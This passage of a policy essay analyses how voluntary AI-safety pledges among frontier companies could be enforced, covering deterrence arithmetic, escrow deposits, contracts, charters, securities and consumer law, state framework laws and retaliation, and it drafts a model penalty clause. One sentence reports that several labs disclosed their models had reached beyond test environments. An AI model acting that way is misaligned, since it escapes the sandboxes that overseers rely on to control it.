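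Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. In practice, a company that ignores the accord risks little beyond its reputation. Even that risk is small if nobody finds out, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that companies do not have to publish their audit results.

Of the seven parts of a complete pledge, the accord has clear parties and some verification. But each company finds its own auditor, and the closest thing to an adjudicator is a committee of the company's own board. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

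The promise about hacking is the most concrete, but a company would still have a defence. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. If it happened again, a company could say that it had kept its promise of robust controls, though they had failed this time.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more positive and considers the accord in many ways a step forward for self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Six rivals signed the accord within 17 days of Amodei's September essay, which shows that they can agree quickly, but they might have taken much longer if it had asked them to give something up.

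### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters cheating if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *G* is what the company gains by cheating, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the chance that it actually has to pay.

Suppose company A is worth $1.75 trillion and could add 5%, or $87.5 billion, to its value by secretly training a model while its rivals hold back. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $175 billion, a tenth of the company's value, to deter cheating.

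That assumes A always pays once inspectors catch it. If A sees only a 60% chance that a court or arbitrator would then make it pay, *p* falls to 30% and the penalty has to exceed $292 billion. A drafter can therefore lower the necessary penalty by improving inspections or making the legal process more certain.

Taking away what A gained also lowers it. If A has to stop using the secret model when inspectors find it, A keeps the $87.5 billion only if it escapes detection. The condition becomes *p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

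| Chance that A has to pay | Penalty needed if A keeps its gain | Penalty needed if A loses its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $875 billion | $788 billion |
| 50% | $175 billion | $88 billion |
| 74% | $118 billion | $31 billion |
| 90% | $97 billion | $10 billion |

(The 74% is the chance that six monthly checks catch a hidden project in the inspection example above.) With good inspections, making A give up the model does far more to deter cheating than raising the fine. The FTC issued a similar order in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial-recognition models it had built from photos of users the company had allegedly misled. A frontier company would find it harder to undo everything it had learned from a secret model, including any research the model had helped with.

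Some breaches are too profitable for any fine to deter. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so if *p* is 50%, even the threat of confiscating all of A would not deter a breach that would more than double A's value. If *p* is 90%, the limit is a tenfold increase. An executive who believes that the winner of the race will dominate the world economy might expect an even larger gain.

### Money in escrow

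The companies could deposit money in advance with an escrow bank, which would pay it out only when the adjudicator says so. This avoids a long fight to collect a fine, but the deposits would have to be very large. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Basu writes. With the same 5% gain and one-in-two chance, its deposit would have to exceed $140 billion, more than four times that $30 billion.

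The arrangement would cost honest companies money too. If A's investors expect a return of 8% and money in escrow earns 4%, a deposit of $175 billion costs them $7 billion a year in forgone returns. If there is also a 1% chance each year that the adjudicator wrongly finds A in breach, A's expected loss rises by $1.75 billion a year.

Deposits work much better against small breaches that inspectors can easily detect. Suppose A could gain 0.1% of its value, or $1.75 billion, by using a new model for research before a 60-day wait is over, and inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing from its computer logs. A $2 billion deposit would then be just enough to deter A. A drafter should use deposits for these breaches and rely on something else, such as a court order, to stop a large secret training run.

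A could also deposit new shares instead of cash. It wouldn't have to raise any money, and the shares would be worth more if cheating made A more valuable. If A loses the shares, they should go to a public fund rather than to its rivals. Companies that stood to receive a tenth of A would have a strong incentive to accuse it of cheating, and competition authorities would be unlikely to welcome rivals owning that much of A.

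An even smaller penalty could deter the person who makes the decision. If A's chief executive owns $5 billion of its shares, a 5% rise in the share price from breaking the promise is worth $250 million to them. If they have a 50% chance of being caught, the threat of losing a little over $500 million, about a tenth of those shares, would outweigh that gain. It might not deter someone who cares more about winning than about money, or who fears that the board will appoint a less scrupulous successor.

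### Who could enforce a pledge

| Source of force | Who could use it | What a breach could cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other signatories | Damages, or an order to stop | Courts may reject a penalty large enough to deter |
| Deposit | The adjudicator and the bank | The deposit | Too small for a decisive breach |
| Company charter | Shareholders | An order to stop | Shareholders can usually amend it |
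| Controlling trust or foundation | Its trustees or directors | Executives' jobs | It may side with the executives |
| Securities law | Regulators and investors | Damages and fines | Investors can sue only if they lost money |
| Deception law | The FTC and state attorneys general | Fines, or deletion of a model | A sincere promise that a company later breaks may not count |
| State laws on safety frameworks | State attorneys general | Usually up to $1 million for a first violation | The company can rewrite its framework |
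| Federal statute | Whomever Congress chooses | Whatever Congress chooses | Congress has not passed one |

### Contracts, charters and controlling bodies

If A, B, C and D exchange promises in a signed contract, and competition law allows it, any of them can sue one that breaks its promise. But American courts generally enforce a sum agreed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the injured party's loss, and they reject a sum meant to punish. This limits deterrence, because when a company might get away with cheating, the penalty has to be larger than the gain. If A's breach would cost B, C and D about $30 billion each, a court might enforce a payment of $90 billion but reject one of $175 billion. Calling the money a deposit doesn't reliably solve this, because judges look at what a clause does.

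An order to stop is probably worth more to B than damages if it comes quickly, but lawsuits between large companies can take years. Some arbitration bodies' rules allow an emergency arbitrator to make a temporary order within about two weeks, and the pledge could name such a body. Arbitration also suits a pledge that includes the Chinese company E, because the United States and China both belong to a 1958 convention under which their courts should enforce foreign arbitration awards. Either country's courts can still refuse on public policy grounds.

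A company can also write the pledge into its charter, the founding document that limits what its managers may do. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a shareholder can ask a court to block an act that the charter forbids. A rival can do this only if it owns shares in the company. Directors and a majority of shareholders can normally amend the charter, but the charter can require a larger majority or the consent of whoever holds a special share. If an independent trustee held that share, the company could not remove the pledge during a race without the trustee's consent.

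Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside bodies with some power over them. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's board. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. Under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated in 2025, a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. This provision is unusually strong, but the committee's express power concerns releases, and halting releases slows development the least.

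Either body could dismiss the executives responsible for a breach, but it might not. Its members would have to believe a rival's inspectors over their own managers, and they might themselves think that their company should win.

### Laws against misleading people

Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, and a company can break a promise without having misled them. If A promises in January to slow down, means it, and changes its mind in June, its January statement was true. An investor who sues for fraud has to show that A knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. US law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, so wording such as Anthropic's "we expect that we would" is unlikely to lead to a successful lawsuit.

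Investors also have to show that they lost money. If A breaks its pledge and its shares rise because it now has the best model, its shareholders have no claim. They would have one only if the shares fell once the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't have to prove a loss, but it does have to show that a statement was false or misleading.

A pledge could require each company to state in its quarterly report whether it had stayed within the limit. This would be a statement of fact about the past, and the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company would have to certify it along with the rest of the report. An executive might be willing to reconsider a promise but not to sign a false statement and risk a personal fine. OpenAI, which has delayed its stock market listing, doesn't file such reports, but it could give the same statement to its private investors,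 whom the law also protects from fraud.

Consumer-protection law has a similar gap. The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It could plausibly act against a company that advertised that it was keeping to a joint limit while secretly exceeding it, but would find it much harder to act against one that openly withdrew from the pledge. The September accord may still be slightly more than morally binding, because the FTC could call it deceptive if a signatory told customers it had all four layers of controls but had never appointed an auditor.

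The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order, by far the largest such penalty at the time. If the chance of detection is one in two, a $5 billion penalty deters a breach worth up to $2.5 billion to the company.

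State attorneys general can seek penalties without waiting for an order. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If each misled customer counts as a separate violation, a company that misled ten million Californian subscribers could in theory owe $25 billion. No judge is likely to award that much, but this is the only existing sanction in this group whose maximum comes near the sums in the deterrence calculation.

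### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a voluntary promise binding. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework or a materially false statement about it. Rivals and customers can't sue under this part of the law.

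If a company wrote a joint limit on pace into its framework, California could therefore enforce the limit without a new law. But the company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Company A could change its framework, start the forbidden training run the same day, and tell the public four weeks later. If Company A promised in the framework to give 90 days' notice of any change to its pledge, starting the run before the notice period ended would at least be a violation.

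New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers have amended it to follow California's law closely. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the act, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier developers' safety frameworks.

The fines are tiny compared with what a company might gain. California would have to prove 175,000 separate violations to reach the $175 billion in the example. These laws are more useful for getting information, because a false statement about compliance is itself a violation and an official investigation can uncover documents that a rival would never see. They may not last, since OpenAI and others want a federal law that would override them.

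### What directors owe their shareholders

For most companies, the duty to shareholders is less of an obstacle to slowing down than executives sometimes suggest. Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. A board could reasonably conclude that a joint slowdown would protect the company from a disaster, a wave of lawsuits or much harsher regulation.

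The directors of an ordinary company do have to connect a decision to pause to its shareholders' interests. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm its business did to the wider economy, because most of its investors also own shares in many other companies. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors serve investors as owners of that one company. Meta's board could therefore join a pause because a catastrophe would ruin Meta, but it would have a weaker legal defense if its only reason was the harm to everyone else.

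Anthropic's directors have more freedom because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware requires directors of these corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's for-profit company is also a public benefit corporation.

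This protects directors who choose to slow down, but it doesn't force them to. Shareholders can sue them for neglecting the public benefit, but people outside the company can't. Suing became much easier when Anthropic went public in November 2026, which Lotz places less than two weeks before the company announced its training delay. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which would be $35 billion of a company worth $1.75 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough. A few hundred concerned people could pool their savings to buy that many shares and sue the board if it abandoned a pledge without considering the public.

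They would probably lose if the board had considered the question and decided to race, since the law requires only an informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. The listing also gives other investors a reason to complain. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus included a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company's caution surprised them. A company that expects to join a pledge should tell investors, preferably before they buy shares.

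### Retaliation by the other companies

If one signatory breaks its promise, the others can punish it without a court by going back to full speed. Suppose A and B receive the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs above every month. If A cheats, it gets 4 a month instead of 3 until B notices, and 1 a month after that. Let *q* be the chance that an undecided race is still undecided a month later, and let *k* be the number of months before B notices. A does better by keeping its promise if *q*ᵏ, the chance that the race is still undecided when B notices, is above one third.

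If the race has a 5% chance of ending each month, the threat of retaliation deters A as long as B would notice a broken pledge within 21 months. At 20%, B has four months, and at 50%, only one. The threat therefore gets weaker as the race nears its end, which is when a pledge matters most.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they leave out the prize for winning. If A could win the race with a single secret training run, it would have no reason to fear that B would start racing again afterwards. The companies could rely on retaliation to enforce an early, moderate slowdown, but they would need some other penalty later.

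Retaliation also hurts those who carry it out. If B, C and D all return to full speed because A cheated, they bring back the danger that led them to sign. They may hesitate, and A may count on that. A threat to respond in proportion is easier to believe. If A used a new model for research 40 days too early, each of the others could use its next model 40 days early, and the pledge would survive.

Suppliers could retaliate faster than rivals. Nvidia signed the White House accord and sells chips to most of the industry, and several AI companies rent computing power from others. If a supplier's contract let it suspend deliveries once A was found to have broken its pledge, A might lack the computing power to continue within days. But the supplier would lose revenue, and Google depends less on chip suppliers because it designs many of its own chips. If rivals jointly asked the supplier to cut A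 off, a court might treat that as an illegal boycott.

### A penalty clause

A drafter can combine several of these measures so that no single one has to bear the whole weight:

> 1. Each signatory states in every quarterly report to its investors whether it has kept this pledge.
> 2. Within 24 hours of a finding of breach, the signatory stops using any model that it trained or improved through the breach, and may not use that model again while the pledge lasts.
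> 3. The signatory loses $2 billion of its deposit to a public fund for safety research, and its chief executive loses a tenth of their shares in the company.
> 4. Each other signatory may exceed the same limit once, by no more than the breach did.
> 5. A signatory that disputes the finding may go to arbitration, but follows paragraph 2 in the meantime.

If A has good reason to expect detection, paragraph 2 is probably the strongest deterrent, because it removes what A hoped to gain. Paragraph 5 matters nearly as much. Without it, A could use the model throughout the dispute and might win the race before the arbitrators decided. But an honest company could lose the use of a model for weeks because of a mistake, so the arbitrators should have a short deadline.

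### Can anyone but a government bind these companies?

Many people think private penalties will never be enough. Experts cited by Fortune in July said the AI companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold them all to the same rules at the same time. Wheeler made the more general point that "power does not regulate itself" in an earlier essay on the Trump administration's AI policy.

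Unlike a contract, a federal statute could bind companies that refused to sign, let officials seize records and question witnesses under oath, and make a serious breach a crime. It would also constrain directors more. They can lawfully decide to break a contract and pay the damages if that is better for the company, but Delaware courts don't allow them to break the law deliberately, even when the fine is smaller than the profit.

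No such statute exists. An executive order Trump issued in June created a framework for the government to examine frontier models early. The framework is voluntary, relies on incentives, and does not make release depend on approval, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that on the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

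Private commitments can serve as the basis for a law. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks for two years when SB 53 made them compulsory, so California's legislators already knew what a framework looked like and that companies could produce one. The signatories of the White House accord themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) likewise recommends that governments accept the common standards proposal AI companies made to world leaders, but bring officials and civil society into the process and make the results enforceable.

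Private commitments can also delay a law by making it look unnecessary. Sacks responded to the accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord a start. The text fits both readings because its sentence about future laws doesn't commit anyone to supporting them.

A pledge can settle in advance whether it will lead to regulation or substitute for it. Its signatories could promise to publish the results of their inspections, give Congress a draft bill containing the same limits within six months, and not lobby against those limits. Each limit in the pledge would lapse only when a law at least as strict took effect. A company that wanted the pledge as a substitute for regulation would have good reason to refuse these terms, and its rivals would learn of the refusal before they slowed down.
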